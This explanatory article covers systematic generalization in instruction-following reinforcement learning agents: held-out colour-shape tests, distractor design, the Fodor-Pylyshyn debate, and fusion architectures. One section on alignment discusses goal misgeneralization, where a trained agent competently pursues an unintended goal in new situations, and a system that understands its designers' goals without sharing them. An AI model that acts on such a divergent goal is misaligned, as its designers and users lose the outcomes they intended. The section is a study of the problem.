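# Systematic generalization of language-specified goals in embodied reinforcement learning agents

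## Agents that are told their goal in words

An instruction-following agent is a trained system that receives observations and a written instruction and chooses actions to carry it out. In most studies the agent is a neural network, its world is a simulation (a flat grid or a 3D room), and its instructions are short English phrases such as "find a red ball". The agent learns by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts the network according to a numerical reward for doing the task. Researchers test whether an agent that has learned "red ball" and "blue hat" will also act correctly on "red hat", a combination absent from training. Systematic generalization is the ability to handle such new combinations of familiar parts correctly.

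Terry Winograd's SHRDLU (1972) obeyed typed commands in a simulated world, but Winograd had to write the grammar and the meaning of each word into the program by hand. In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017), Hermann, Hill and colleagues at DeepMind instead trained an agent to learn the words from pixels and reward. In the same year, Devendra Singh Chaplot and colleagues trained agents to follow instructions in ViZDoom, a research environment made from the video game Doom. *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019; published at ICLR 2020) examined which features of an agent's surroundings help it to generalize. Many later agents start from large models pretrained on text and images rather than from random weights, as the earlier ones did.

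### One episode

Training consists of a very large number of episodes, each a short, self-contained attempt at one instruction. In one task that Hill and colleagues used, the agent begins in a small 3D room, facing two objects, with the instruction "find a red ball". One object is a red ball, and the other is a distractor, which does not fit the instruction but may share the target's colour (a red hat) or shape (a blue ball).

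At every time step, the agent receives an image of the room from its own position and the instruction as a string of words, which stays the same throughout the episode. One part of the network encodes the image and another reads the words in order. The network combines the two encodings and passes the result to a memory component, which keeps track of earlier steps. The network then uses the state of that memory to compute a probability for each available action, such as moving forward or turning left. The agent takes one action, and the cycle repeats until it bumps into an object, which ends the episode. The agent receives a positive reward if the object is the red ball and no reward if it is the distractor.

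Hermann and colleagues used different settings in a similar two-object room. They gave a reward of 1 for choosing the right object and −1 for the wrong one, and started a new episode if the agent had chosen neither after 300 steps.

The function that turns what the agent sees and reads into a choice of action is its policy. Researchers write it π(a|s), the probability of action a given the state s, where s here stands for the contents of the network's memory. Training looks for a policy with a high expected return, and the return is the sum of the rewards with later ones counting for less:

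r₀ + λr₁ + λ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and λ is a discount between 0 and 1. In the red ball task only the final step brings a reward, so the sum has a single nonzero term. With λ at 0.99, a ball reached after 20 steps is worth about 0.82 and one reached after 100 steps about 0.37, which favours a policy that goes straight to the ball.

A reward that comes only at the end doesn't show which of the earlier actions earned it. This is a difficulty even for simple instructions. In another of Hill and colleagues' environments, a 3D room with 26 available actions, finding a toothbrush takes around 20 decisions. Their agents, like those of Hermann and colleagues, learned by an actor-critic method, in which the network outputs both a policy (the actor) and an estimate of the return the agent can expect from its present state (the critic). If an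 action turns out better than the critic estimated, the training algorithm changes the weights to make that action more probable in similar states, and if it turns out worse, less probable. The algorithm also uses the outcome to correct the critic.

Suppose that early in training the agent bumps into one of the two objects at random. It finds the right one half the time, so with rewards of 1 and 0, and ignoring discounting, the critic's estimate settles near 0.5. When an episode ends at the red ball, the reward is 0.5 above the estimate, and the update strengthens the actions that led there. When an episode ends at the hat, the reward is 0.5 below the estimate, and the update weakens the actions that led to the hat. Either object may be the target, so a policy that ignores the words cannot do better than half. Over thousands of episodes, the updates therefore favour policies whose choices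 depend on the instruction. But the reward is only a number and does not specify colour or shape, so an update strengthens whatever computation led to the right object, including one that relied on another cue that happened to correlate with the colour.

### Systematicity

Whether a network trained this way will treat "red" as a reusable part is a new version of an old dispute. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with neural networks. They observed that human abilities come in clusters. For example, anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They called this property systematicity and illustrated it by comparing native speakers with someone who has learned a language from an enormous phrase book. The phrase-book learner might know how to say that Granny's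 cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, while a native speaker who can say one can always say the other.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation was that sentences, and the thoughts behind them, have parts. If "John" and "Mary" are noun phrases, "loves" is a verb that takes an object, and the grammar allows noun phrase, verb, noun phrase, then a system that can form "John loves Mary" can also form "Mary loves John". The parts must also mean roughly the same thing wherever they occur, which they called the principle of compositionality. For example, "brown cow" implies "brown" only because "brown" keeps its meaning next to "cow". A symbolic program stores and manipulates such parts explicitly, but a network doesn't have to. Its architecture allows it to have a unit that stands for John loving Mary without one for Mary loving John. They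 concluded that networks might describe how the brain implements a symbolic system, but could not replace the symbolic account of thought.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives an example that is almost an agent task: anyone who can learn to prefer a red cube to a green square can also learn to prefer a green cube to a red square.

It is easy to take the 1988 argument for a stronger claim than it was. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that someone could build a network with both abilities. Their complaint was that connectionism gives no reason why every mind that has one should have the other. The replies went in several directions:

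- Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, rejected the premise that connectionists do without structured representations, since many of them had been trying to build such representations into networks.
- David Chalmers objected that the argument proves too much. It would apply to every neural network, and the brain is one.
- Kenneth Aizawa, Robert Matthews and Robert Hadley pointed out that a programmer can also write a symbolic system that handles "John loves Mary" and fails on "Mary loves John", so symbols alone do not explain systematicity either.
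- Others doubted that people are as systematic as the argument requires.

Paul Smolensky, one of the chief connectionists, conceded more. According to Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, he accepted that symbolic systems are systematic almost automatically, while making networks systematic takes considerable ingenuity. He proposed a network that explicitly combines a code for a role, such as the one who loves, with a code for whoever fills it.

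Hadley also sorted systematicity into grades, which help in judging what a test on agents demands. The weakest grade requires only that a network recognize new sequences of words. Strong systematicity requires it to handle a word in a grammatical position that the word never occupied in training, such as "Mary" as subject after appearing only as object. Strong semantic systematicity also requires it to assign the right meaning. A "red hat" test does not fit neatly into any of these grades. The grammatical demand is weak, because "red" has appeared before other nouns in training and "hat" after other colours, but the agent must get the meaning right to go to the correct object.

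The dispute continues. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a standard network on a long series of small artificial languages. They then gave the network and 25 people the same test: inferring the meanings of invented words from a few examples and using those words in new combinations. The people gave the strictly correct answer 80.7% of the time. The network's best run did so 82.4% of the time when the researchers sampled its answers, and every time when they took its most probable answer. Lake and Baroni said they had met the 1988 challenge.

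Goodale and Mascarenhas dispute this. They tested the variant of the network that had generalized best on 100 randomly generated strings from the same kind of language. However they matched words to colours, it got the same 51 strings right and the same 25 wrong. Trained on rules that repeat a colour between two and eight times, it could not learn one that repeats a colour nine times. They also object that good behaviour would not settle the original question. A lookup table that lists all four sentences of a tiny language gives perfectly systematic output, but it does not explain why every speaker has all four. This objection seems a fair reading of the 1988 paper, but it matters less for research on agents, where the practical question is what a trained agent does with an instruction it has not seen before. Experiments can answer that whichever side is right about explanation.

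Hill and colleagues treat generalization in networks as a matter of degree and ask under what conditions it occurs. The usual measure is the share of test episodes in which the agent picks the right object. With two objects in the room, guessing scores 50%, so a score of 80% means that the agent has learned something that carries over to new instructions, though not reliably. People scored 80.7% in Lake and Baroni's experiment, which suggests that they don't generalize perfectly either.

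### Representing a concept and having a goal about it

The same experiments bear on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. A system may represent a concept without its goal being about that concept. For example, if the distractor in the red ball episode is a blue ball, the agent has to tell it apart from the target to pass it by, so the network carries information about the blue ball even though the agent is not trying to reach it. Similarly, a good swindler understands very well what the victim cares about but does not share the victim's goals.

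An advanced system could know what its designers mean by, say, human welfare without having it as a goal. The alignment question is whether training by reward can make the concept they chose the system's goal. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that no one knows how to do this. He says existing methods can at best aim a system at "relatively shallow functions of the sense data and reward", not at particular objects or properties in the world that produces the data. He grants that a system might come to pursue something in the world by accident, but denies that anyone has a method for choosing what that is.

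Training might correct an agent's beliefs without correcting its goal. False beliefs lead to wrong predictions, which training corrects, but there is no such penalty for a goal that matches the intended one in every training case and differs elsewhere. The result could be goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. Some alignment researchers reject this framing. They see reward as a signal that reshapes the network and need not describe the goal, so they focus on which computations it strengthens. Experiments can partly answer that question.

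An instruction word is a convenient, simple case for such experiments because the designer of a simulated room knows exactly what "red" should refer to, having written the program that put the red object there. That program can base the reward on what is in the room, while the agent receives only pixels and words. Nobody can write a similar program to check whether an action served human welfare. The designer can then look for binding, the learned link by which a word makes behaviour depend on a particular object or property, and test it on pairings kept out of training. The case is also limited because the goal comes from outside, in words, and may change with the next episode, so an agent that goes to red things when told to has no lasting preference for them.

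The designer also decides which objects the agent could confuse with the target. Hermann and colleagues give the example of the instruction "pick the pink striped ladder", where the room might contain that ladder, an entirely pink ladder, a pink striped chair and a blue striped hairbrush. An agent that ignored "striped" would sometimes pick the entirely pink ladder, and one that ignored "ladder" would sometimes pick the chair. But an agent that ignored "pink" could still pick correctly every time, because the target is the only striped ladder in the room. The designer would have to add an object such as a blue striped ladder to detect this error.

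## How a test on unseen word combinations is built

Building such a test requires two lists of words that combine freely, such as colours and shapes. The agent trains on most of the pairings and then faces instructions that use only the rest, called the held-out combinations. The test is zero-shot, meaning the agent gets no further training before researchers score it on these instructions.

### The colour-shape split

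Hill and colleagues used ten colours and ten shapes. They divided each list into a group of eight and a group of two, which sorts the 100 possible pairs into four blocks:

| | tv, ball, balloon, cake, can, cassette, chair, guitar | hat, ice lolly |
|---|---|---|
| **black, magenta, blue, cyan, yellow, grey, pink, orange** | 64 pairs for training | 16 pairs for training |
| **red, green** | 16 pairs for training | 4 pairs for the test |

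The agent trains on 96 pairs. The test consists of "red hat", "green hat", "red ice lolly" and "green ice lolly".

The agent can learn the words "red" and "green" only from pairs such as "red ball" and "green chair", and "hat" only from pairs such as "blue hat". Without these pairs, a failure on "red hat" might only mean that the agent had never learned one of the words. With them, the agent meets "red" with eight shapes and "hat" with eight colours, but it never gets a reward for going to a red hat when told to.

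Eight partners per word is probably more than necessary. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained image generators from scratch on simple coloured shapes and varied how many colours each shape appeared in. With two colours per shape, the generators drew about 40% of the unseen combinations correctly. With four colours the figure ranged from 59% to 100%, and with six or more it was always 100%. Adding more images of the same combinations didn't consistently help. These generators receive colour and shape as labels, so the thresholds may differ for an agent that has to learn from pixels and reward. Colour and shape also seem to be an easy pair. When Sethi and colleagues paired size with shape and trained on three quarters of the combinations, the generators got the size right only 72% of the time on the rest.

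The test set is also very small. Hill's agents averaged 97% in a 3D room and 91% in a flat grid, but on only four phrases made from four words. Rearranging the objects can create any number of test episodes but no new phrases. An agent that handled three of the phrases perfectly and guessed on the fourth would score 87.5%, not far below the grid result. Hill and colleagues trained five agents in each condition from different random weights, but tested all five on the same four phrases, so the spread between their scores doesn't show whether "pink guitar" would have been harder than "red hat".

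*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes a more thorough, pair-wise method that trains a separate model for every held-out combination. For Hill's 100 pairs, that would take 100 training runs, or 500 with five agents each. Withholding more pairs at once requires fewer training runs. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026), which tests networks that answer questions about images, reserves 20% of all combinations for the test and trains on 80%, 40% or 20%. On one of its three image collections, even the 20% setting was too easy, so the researchers cut training to 10%, 5% and 1% of the combinations.

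### Distractors and cheating agents

What a score means depends on the other object in the room. Suppose that the instruction is "find a red hat" and that the distractor is a red ice lolly in half of the trials and a green hat in the other half. An agent that reads only the colour word picks correctly whenever the distractor is green. When both objects are red it has to guess. The scores for four kinds of agent are:

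| Agent | Distractor shares the colour | Distractor shares the shape | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Reads only the colour | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Reads only the shape | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Reads both words | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The equal mix is an assumption for illustration. Hill and colleagues included both kinds of distractor but did not give the proportions. If a share p of the distractors have the target's colour and the rest have its shape, the colour reader scores 1 − p/2 and the shape reader scores (1 + p)/2. With p at 0.2, for example, the colour reader gets 90% and the shape reader 60%. The two scores always add up to 150%, so an equal mix makes the higher score as low as possible.

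An agent that ignores half of the phrase would score 75%, so a score of 80% is only five points better. An agent that used both words in a fifth of the trials and only the colour in the rest would also score 80%.

Hill's agents scored 98% or 99% on the training pairs, so they were not ignoring a word there, but they could still ignore one in a new phrase. An agent that had learned 96 phrases as separate units, like the phrase-book learner that Fodor and Pylyshyn imagined, would have no entry for "red hat" and might respond to "red" alone. It would then score about 75% on the test, so the scores of 91% and 97% are evidence against this explanation.

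Choosing distractors at random would make the test nearly useless, because an agent that used only the colour word would still score about 95%. Of the 99 other colour-shape pairs, nine share the target's colour, nine share its shape and 81 share neither. The agent would have to guess only when the distractor was one of the nine that share the target's colour.

Something similar happened in gSCAN, a 2020 benchmark by Laura Ruis and colleagues. A network reads a command and a description of a grid of objects, then has to produce the whole sequence of moves. It learns from correct examples, not from reward. One test withholds the phrase "yellow square" from training. *ReaSCAN* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2021) found that a network needed both words to find the target in 62.7% of the test examples. Colour alone was enough in 25.2%, shape alone in 10.6%, and either word alone in another 1.4%.

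Wu and colleagues built a replacement in which the grid for "yellow square" always contains yellow objects that aren't square and squares that aren't yellow. They also measured the effect of distractor choice, using long commands with no held-out combinations, such as "walk to the object that is in the same row as a red circle and in the same column as a blue square". A standard network produced the right moves 90% of the time with random distractors and 53% of the time with distractors chosen to compete with the target. A network that represents the objects as a graph scored 98% and 97%, so most of the difference between the two networks appeared only with competing distractors.

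A designer also has to decide whether the held-out object may appear in training as a distractor. In one of the *ReaSCAN* tests, red squares are never the target in training and no command mentions them, but they appear in the background of more than 266,000 examples. The graph network scored 42% on this test, compared with 92% on "yellow square", and the standard network scored 15%, compared with 50%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the networks had to learn what a red square is from background objects alone. The networks may also have learned from those examples that a red square is never the target. An agent trained by reward could learn the same about red hats if it met them only as the wrong choice.

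### From words to pairs and from pairs to words

Hermann and colleagues used 40 shapes and 13 colours in their test, which makes 520 possible pairs. In their composition experiment, the agents trained on single words ("ladder", "red") and some of the pairs, then had to follow instructions with new pairs. In their decomposition experiment, the agents trained only on pairs, then had to follow single-word instructions.

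The agents succeeded in both cases. The decomposition result is perhaps more surprising, because those agents had trained only on phrases like "red chair" and "red balloon", never on "red" alone. The targets of these phrases had only their colour in common. A learner that stored a separate entry for each phrase would have had no entry for "red".

An agent can also pass the test by elimination if the distractor is familiar. When the instruction is "red ladder", a new pair, and the other object is a blue chair that the agent knows from training, the agent might choose the ladder without understanding the phrase, simply by matching the unfamiliar phrase to the unfamiliar object. Hermann and colleagues prevented this by taking the test distractors from the test pairs as well, so that both objects were equally new as targets. Hill's four test pairs allow the same precaution, because a red hat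 can be placed next to a green hat or a red ice lolly.

Hermann and colleagues do not make clear which pairs they held out. They list five shapes and four colours, and their main text, read literally, removes every pair that contains any of them. That would be 205 of the 520 pairs, or 39%. But in their figure caption, they put the held-out share at about 10% and give "blue ladder" as a training example, although "ladder" is one of the five listed shapes. "Blue ladder" makes sense as a training pair only if they held out just the pairs that join a listed shape to a listed colour, such as "red ladder". There are only 20 such pairs, about 4% of the total, so this reading does not match the caption's 10% either.

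The smaller set of 20 pairs is more likely. Removing all 205 would have left agents trained only on pairs with no exposure to "red" or "ladder", so they could not have learned what those words meant. Holding out 20 would also be the same kind of split as Hill's. The 10% figure remains unexplained, though it would be about right if only 16 of the 40 shapes were in use (20 of 208 pairs). The main finding holds either way, but the number of test pairs in the older study is a reconstruction, which matters when comparing the two studies.

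### New scenes, new combinations and new words

Researchers use "generalization" to mean success on several different kinds of test. The easiest kind changes only the scene, giving the agent an instruction it knows in a room it hasn't seen, with the objects in new places. Many reinforcement learning benchmarks do this by generating levels at random and keeping some for the test. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that when an agent trains on the full range of levels except for a few random ones, the test shows little more than that the agent did not memorize particular levels. An agent that stored 96 phrases as separate entries could get a perfect score on such a test.

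It's easy to run a new-scene test by accident. *From Sound to Sense* (2026) examines a standard test set for networks that find objects in satellite images from a description. The test set's 7,500 queries contain 278 combinations of an attribute and a category, and all but one, "brown" with "ground track field", also occur in training. A high score on this test set therefore doesn't show that a network can handle new combinations.

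An agent can't succeed by looking up whole phrases when a test uses new combinations of known words, as in the tests of Hill and Hermann. If the distractors are well chosen, success shows that both words affect the agent's choice in a pairing it was never trained on. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, still class visual tests that recombine attributes as tests of weak systematicity, the bottom of Hadley's scale, because the concepts always play the same role. In these datasets, for example, a colour always fills the inside of a shape and never just its outline. Like Goodale and Mascarenhas, they hold that good behaviour alone doesn't answer Fodor and Pylyshyn. They also point to evidence that benchmarks meant to measure this same ability rank the same kinds of model differently, so a good result on one split is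 weak evidence about the next.

If a test command contains a word that never appeared in a training command, the agent must have learned the word's meaning some other way. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2018), in *Interactive Grounded Language Acquisition and Generalization in a 2D World*, taught such words through questions. Their agent moved around a small maze, followed commands and answered questions about what it saw. Some words, such as "watermelon", occurred in training only as answers, and the agent then had to obey commands that contained them. It could obey them because the network used the same function to match a word to the image in both tasks.

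Yu and colleagues also tested new combinations, and they class Hermann's experiments and those of Chaplot and colleagues as the same kind of test. When the zero-shot portion was set at half, the agent reached the right place in 84.3% of trials with new combinations and 85.2% with new words, compared with 90.5% in the ordinary setting. The new-word result shows that the agent could apply a meaning learned in one activity to another, but it is not evidence that the agent can understand a word it has had no chance to learn.

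### The interpolation objection

A sceptic can accept all of these results but say the agent is only interpolating. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) distinguishes interpolation between known examples from extrapolation beyond the space they cover, and argues that neural networks generalize well only when the test is similar enough to the training data for interpolation to work. "Red hat" seems to be a case of interpolation, because it lies between known examples such as red balls and blue hats. Even people who build such tests use the word. Yu and colleagues call new combinations "interpolation", and Kirk and colleagues call them "combinatorial interpolation".

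Whether the label is correct depends on the definition. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, count a new example as interpolation if it lies within the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every training point. They argue that this almost never happens in more than about 100 dimensions. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so by this definition even a new view of a familiar red ball is extrapolation.

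"Red hat" fails the geometric test even in a very simple coding of the words. Give each of Hill's 20 words its own axis, and write "red hat" as a 1 on the "red" axis, a 1 on the "hat" axis and 0 on all the others. Points in the convex hull are weighted averages of training phrases. An average with a full 1 for "red" can include only red phrases, and no red phrase in training contains "hat", so "red hat" lies outside. But simple arithmetic on training phrases still gets there:

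red hat = red ball + blue hat − blue ball

A network that gave each object one score for colour and one for shape, then added them, would handle "red hat" without further training, but a network that stored each phrase as a unit would not. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses a similar idea, that a network may transform its inputs into an internal space where simple interpolation is enough and still do badly on inputs far from its training data. A held-out combination is a reasonable way to test whether training gave the network a space with separate directions for colour and shape.

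Hill and colleagues anticipated the objection. They grant that their results can always be described as interpolation, and they decline to argue over what they call a "thorny philosophical distinction". They say only that the test stimuli differ categorically from the training data. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks calling the result interpolation makes it trivial, since a phrase-book learner would have failed the test. It doesn't address Marcus's worry about what happens outside the range of the training data.

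Results from image generators support this worry. Sethi and colleagues trained one generator on three quarters of the combinations of size, position, shape and colour. On the unseen combinations, it got all four properties right every time. But it got the size right in only 55% of cases when asked for sizes outside the training range, and it never got the position right when asked for positions outside the range. If agents are similar, a perfect score on "red hat" is no reason to expect an agent to cope with a hat much larger than any it saw in training.

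## How a word becomes connected to what the agent sees

For an agent to pass a "red hat" test, the word "red" has to change how its network responds to red things in the picture, including red things that were never targets in training. The agent that Hill and colleagues used in all their experiments is a good example because they kept its design simple so that the results would not depend on specialized components.

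### From the image and the words to an action

The image enters a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across it. Each kernel produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the image contains the pattern the kernel detects. Hill's network has three stages, with 64, 64 and 32 maps. Each stage takes the previous stage's maps as input, so later maps can respond to more complex patterns, such as a shape instead of a patch of colour. A separate network, an LSTM, processes the instruction one word at a time, carrying information forward from earlier words, and produces 128 numbers that encode the phrase.

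Fusion combines the encoded instruction with the encoded image. Hill's agent flattens the final feature maps into one list of numbers and appends the 128 numbers for the phrase. The agent's memory is a second LSTM. To score the possible actions, the network multiplies the state of this memory by a matrix with one row of 128 weights for each action, which makes 3,328 weights for the 26 actions of the 3D room. One more row of 128 weights gives the critic's estimate.

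This network starts with random weights and no built-in word meanings, so training has to connect the word "red", through the fusion step, to the actions that bring the agent to a red object. The form of the fusion step affects how hard this connection is to learn.

### Three kinds of fusion

Suppose the encoded image x consists of d feature maps, where x[i, j, k] is the value of map i at row j and column k, and that the vector l encodes the instruction. Hill's method is concatenation:

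output = [vec(x); l]

Here vec(x) is the list of all the numbers in the maps. Chaplot, Rajagopal and colleagues (2017), in *Gated-Attention Architectures for Task-Oriented Language Grounding*, proposed a method that multiplies instead:

a = σ(Wl + b)
output[i, j, k] = a[i] · x[i, j, k]

W and b are learned weights, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The result, a, is what Chaplot and colleagues call the attention vector, and it has one number for each feature map. A value near 1 leaves the map almost unchanged, and a value near 0 suppresses it.

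FiLM, short for feature-wise linear modulation, scales each map and also shifts it:

output[i, j, k] = (1 + γ[i]) · x[i, j, k] + β[i]

The network computes γ and β from the instruction. The formula follows the form given in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) for a robot policy. It adds 1 to γ, so setting γ and β to zero leaves the image features unchanged. Gated attention is the special case in which the shift β is zero and the scale 1 + γ lies between 0 and 1, while FiLM can also amplify a feature map or reverse its sign. AGILE, which trains a reward model alongside the agent, also uses FiLM.

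To illustrate gating, suppose three objects are in view and there are only four feature maps, which respond to green, red, pillars and torches. The instruction is "green pillar".

| Feature map | Left: green torch | Centre: green pillar | Right: red pillar | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Red | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Pillar | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Torch | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Sum before gating** | 2 | 2 | 2 | |
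| **Sum after gating** | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | |

Before gating, the three objects have equal totals. After gating, the green pillar has the highest total, so a later layer could find it by adding up the maps at each location. If the instruction changes to "red pillar", the gates for green and red swap values and the totals become 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8, so the object on the right has the highest total.

Each gate could have a default input of −2.2, which the sigmoid turns into 0.1, and the matching word could add 4.4, which raises the gate to 0.9. An agent could then learn the effect of "red" from "red torch" and the effect of "pillar" from "green pillar", and these separate scores for colour and shape would let it handle the held-out pair "red pillar" without further training. But the formula doesn't guarantee that a network will learn this scheme. The vector l encodes the phrase as a whole, so the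 network could also learn an unrelated set of gates for every phrase.

Concatenation makes the same behaviour harder to reach. If the next layer only added up weighted inputs, the words and the image would make separate contributions to the score of each action. The word "green" could then make the agent favour turning left in general, but it could not make the agent turn towards wherever the green object happened to be. For that the network needs a nonlinear step, for example a unit that computes

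max(0, g + w − 1)

where g is 1 if there is something green on the left and w is 1 if the instruction contains "green". The unit outputs 1 only if both are true. A concatenating network can build such units, since nonlinear layers follow the fusion step, but it may need separate ones for each location. A gate applies to its whole feature map, so whatever the agent learns about "green" in one part of the picture holds everywhere.

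Similarly, the policies in the robot study tended to rely on visual cues that happened to predict the right action rather than on the instruction, so the designers added FiLM. They found that FiLM worked badly when they scaled each image patch as a unit.

### Gating against concatenation

Chaplot's agents faced five objects in a ViZDoom room and had to reach the right one within 30 steps. Of the 70 instructions, such as "Go to the short red torch", they trained on 55. The other 15 contained new combinations of attribute and object and appeared only in the test. In easy mode the objects stood in five fixed places in a row. In medium mode they were anywhere in the agent's view, and in hard mode the agent also started from a random place and might have to turn around to find them. The reinforcement learning agents reached the right object in these shares of episodes:

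| Fusion | Easy, trained | Easy, unseen | Medium, trained | Medium, unseen | Hard, trained | Hard, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Gated attention | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

The hard-mode scores on unseen instructions, 0.73 for the gated agent and 0.12 for the concatenating agent, are a poor comparison of how well the two generalize, because the concatenating agent had barely learned the task. It scored only 0.24 on the instructions it had trained on, and picking one of five objects at random gives 0.20. Medium mode allows a better comparison, because both agents had learned most of the training instructions. On unseen instructions, the concatenating agent scored 26 points lower than in training, and the gated agent 14 points lower. In easy mode, both were perfect in training and lost about 20 points on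 unseen instructions. Each figure is an average over 100 episodes, so differences of a few points mean little.

Gating therefore seems to have helped mostly with learning the task when the objects could be anywhere, and less with new combinations. This would be expected if a gate's main advantage is that it works the same way at every location. The gated network was slightly smaller than the concatenation network (3.39 million weights against 3.44 million). It also beat concatenation in every mode when Chaplot and colleagues trained the agents to imitate an expert, although no imitating agent scored above 0.36 in hard mode.

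These tests are less strict than Hill's in one respect, because Chaplot and colleagues picked the four wrong objects at random instead of choosing them to compete with the target.

The attention vectors have 64 entries, one per feature map. Entry 18 was high for instructions about armour, entry 8 for skull-shaped keys and entry 36 for pillars. For instructions that said only "object", as in "red object", no single entry was high every time, which makes sense because the word does not pick out a shape. The vectors for unseen instructions followed the same pattern. The researchers also plotted all the vectors with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together. Instructions with the same colour word formed clusters, and so did instructions about the same type of object.

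This is good evidence that the network didn't store each phrase as a unit. It is weaker evidence about vision, because the attention vector depends only on the words, so the pattern would look the same even if feature map 36 responded to something other than pillars. The claim that the map responds to pillars is an inference from the agent usually reaching them.

Hill's agent used plain concatenation and scored 97% on held-out pairs in a 3D room, so systematic generalization does not require gating. The two studies differ in many ways, though. Hill's task had only two objects, both in front of the agent at the start, which made it closer to Chaplot's easy mode, where concatenation did as well as gating. The studies suggest that a simple network can represent the right solution and that a better-suited design makes it easier to find through training.

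### Where the words should enter

Multiplying by the instruction early on can also go badly wrong. Hashemi Dijujin, Razavi Rohani and colleagues (2025), in *Inductive Biases for Zero-shot Systematic Generalization in Language-informed Reinforcement Learning*, compared several designs in BabyAI, a grid world with automatically generated instructions. They held out every instruction that mentioned certain combinations, such as "red box" or "green ball", and trained on the rest. These are the average success rates on the held-out instructions over six tasks:

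| Design | How the instruction enters | Success |
|---|---|---|
| FiLM | Scales and shifts the image features before memory | 0.09 |
| CNN-GRU | Concatenated after memory, just before the action | 0.74 |
| No vision network | Concatenated after memory | 0.75 |
| Cross-attention | Each location takes a weighted mix of the words | 0.76 |
| ICMO | Concatenated at memory, which feeds back to vision | 0.97 |

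The FiLM agent had trouble with some of the training tasks too, but on others it learned the training instructions and failed on the new ones. On a task that mixed commands to pick up, approach or open things, its average return was about 0.74 in training and 0.04 in the test. One possible reason is that the held-out objects appeared in training only as distractors, like the red squares in *ReaSCAN*, so an agent whose image features depended on the instruction from the start could have learned to leave them alone.

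ICMO, the researchers' own design, replaces the usual vision network with a set of small networks that act as rules. For each cell in its view, the agent selects one rule and one other cell as context, then applies the rule to the two cells together. The instruction is fed into the agent's memory, and the memory's state from the previous step helps select the context cell. The words can therefore influence what the agent looks at without directly altering the image features.

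Hashemi Dijujin and colleagues conclude that language should enter late, after the network has processed what it sees. Their follow-up tests only partly support this. When they put a FiLM step in front of the rule-based network, it scored 0.85 on three tasks, compared with 0.90 when the words entered at the memory and 0.86 when they entered after it. On one of the three tasks, the early version scored highest. So early fusion alone does not explain a score of 0.09. They ran each model with only two random seeds.

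BabyAI is also an unusual test of vision because it gives the agent a code for the type, colour and status of each cell in a 7 × 7 view instead of an image. Colour and shape are already separate in this code, which is probably why an agent with no vision network did as well as one with a convolutional network. Chaplot's agents received pixels and had to learn to separate colour from shape, so the two results don't contradict each other.

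### The design of the vision network

*Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (León, Shanahan and Belardinelli, 2022) changed only the agent's vision network. The agent's worlds were grids of square tiles, each 9 pixels wide in the world modelled on the game Minecraft. If the kernels are 3 pixels wide and move 3 pixels at a time, two layers turn each of these tiles into one cell of the final feature maps. A common network for Atari games uses kernels 8 pixels wide that move 4 pixels at a time, so its cells mix neighbouring tiles and the same object produces different numbers in different places. León and colleagues call a network strongly aligned if its output has one cell per tile, and weakly aligned if the kernels and steps only divide evenly into the tile.

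They also devised a test for whether an agent follows its instruction. Each map contains one object with a reward and one with a penalty. A reliable instruction points to the rewarded object and a deceptive one to the penalized object. An agent that follows instructions will do well with reliable ones and badly with deceptive ones, while an agent that ignores them will score the same with both. Each cell in the table gives the reliable score, then the deceptive score. A random walker scores 1. The "picture" columns come from the Minecraft-like world, where the instruction is an image of the target. The "not X" columns come from a second world, where the instruction tells the agent in words to reach something other than X.

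| Vision network | Picture, 6 objects | Picture, 20 objects | "Not X", 6 objects | "Not X", 20 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari network | 3.89 / 3.92 | 4.14 / 4.16 | 2.83 / 0.44 | 2.77 / 0.34 |
| Residual network | 3.72 / 3.42 | 3.30 / 1.10 | 3.02 / 2.97 | 5.05 / 0.20 |
| Strongly aligned | 3.25 / 0.26 | 5.43 / 0.11 | 2.01 / 0.41 | 5.03 / 0.16 |
| Strongly aligned, untrained | 3.95 / 0.74 | 3.95 / 1.10 | 1.61 / 0.75 | 2.16 / 0.98 |

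With picture instructions, the Atari agent moved around efficiently but ignored what the instruction showed. In the second world, tiles are 8 pixels wide, which makes the Atari network weakly aligned, and it followed new instructions there. When training included only six objects, every network with no alignment failed.

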